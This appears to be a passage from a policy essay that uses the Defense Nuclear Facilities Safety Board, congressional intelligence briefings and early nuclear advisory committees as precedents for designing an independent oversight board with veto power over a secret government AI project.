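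A 1980 law lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress. The White House also briefed only a few members on a warrantless wiretapping program that the National Security Agency (NSA) began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not judge the program without consulting his staff, which the rules forbade. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The program continued, and most members of Congress learned of it from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

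Legislators who know about a secret program may be keener on it than its scientists are. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had staff with security clearances and its own experts. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, had the staff study the hydrogen bomb in the fall of 1949 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950, foreword), and he pressed Truman to build it. The committee's staff director, William Borden, later accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent.

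### The board that watches the weapons plants

Hastings-Woodhouse uses the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for choosing the members of an AI board. Congress created it in 1988, after safety scandals at nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five nuclear safety experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They send recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond but may reject them. The board has never had the power to shut down a plant.

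For most of three decades, the Energy Department gave the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board what they asked for. In 2018 it issued an order restricting their access, and Congress responded by strengthening the law. The amendment replaced "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" (U.S. Code, *Board recommendations*, 2023). As of July 2025, the board had no refusals to report (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025).

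By then the board was losing members. A retirement in January 2025 left two, one fewer than it needs to issue formal recommendations, and since October 2025 it has had one, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The same defense act that strengthened the board's access also barred most members from staying on until a successor arrived, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

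In March 2026 two senior department officials told field offices to withhold draft safety rules from the board and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters. They argued that the board had exceeded its legal authority and that the secretary, who owns and runs the plants, must keep control of all decisions. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in an April letter that the law lets the board decide what access it needs. The secretary may refuse only individuals who lack a clearance or have no need for the information.

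In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and that the board's difficulties were the most significant in its history. Its staff could not finish checking electrical testers that workers use when they assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could be dangerous. The department was increasing production at the time. In November the board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

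### What a secret check needs

These bodies most obviously lacked the legal power to halt the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has that power over civilian power plants, and Hastings-Woodhouse calls the commission perhaps the closest parallel to her board. But it does not regulate the weapons plants, so her proposal to give outside experts a veto over a secret military program has little precedent in the United States.

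A veto is of little use to people who cannot judge the evidence. Rockefeller lacked the expertise to do so, unlike the physicists of 1949. Expertise on AI risk is scarcer than expertise on reactors, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns against choosing members by their publications alone. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggests looking for members at CAISI, METR, Redwood Research and the Pentagon's testing offices.

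Overseers also need an income that the program cannot take away. Professors on JASON could afford to lose a contract. A board member who hoped to work for the only AI project in the country would find it harder to vote against it, so the law could bar members from working there afterwards. The law could also let another body decide on members' clearances, since the agency could otherwise remove a critic by withdrawing their clearance. Independence depends too on who appoints the members. Cary reports in *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that in 2026 the Energy Department remade the citizens' board that advises on the Hanford cleanup, and local groups, which used to nominate their own members, must now accept the White House's choices.

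The clearest difference between the 1949 committee and the 1956 reactor committee was that the reactor committee's advice reached the public. Neither committee's advice was followed, but Murray's disclosure of the reactor advice led to a law within about a year, while the 1949 advice on the hydrogen bomb stayed secret for 24 years. An AI board could publish the result of each vote and keep the technical reasons secret.

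### When the threat becomes the reason to skip the check

A government that makes a project secret because it fears attack can use the same fear to suspend the project's checks. In 1950 Truman asked what the Russians could do, which left little room for his advisers' views on what the bomb would do. The law governing the safety board already allows for such pressure. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary can set aside a recommendation he has accepted if carrying it out would affect his ability to supply the weapons the country needs that year, as long as he reports this to the president and Congress.

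Supporters of legal checks reply that rules written before a crisis are harder to drop. The wiretapping program is a fair test of this claim. Since 1978 the law had required a court order for such surveillance, and President Bush secretly bypassed that requirement within weeks of the September 11 attacks. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers refused to certify part of the program as legal. Bush renewed the program anyway, then agreed to changes when several of the lawyers prepared to resign. After the press exposed the program, the administration brought it under the court's supervision in 2007, and Congress loosened the law in 2008. The 1978 law did not prevent the breach, but it gave officials grounds to refuse and provided a court that could later supervise the program.

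The safety board's experience is less encouraging. The department restricted it without an emergency. Congress strengthened the law after the 2018 order, but a similar attempt followed in 2026. The plants kept running while the board had too few members to issue formal recommendations.

An AI board could reverse that default. If the law required the board's approval before any training run, an empty board would stop the project instead of leaving it without oversight, and a president in a hurry would have a reason to fill the seats. He could fill them with loyalists, so the voting rule matters. On a five-member board with at most three members from one party, a two-thirds vote would require four members, including at least one from outside the president's party. But if the rule counted only filled seats, two vacancies would let two members of his own party approve the run.
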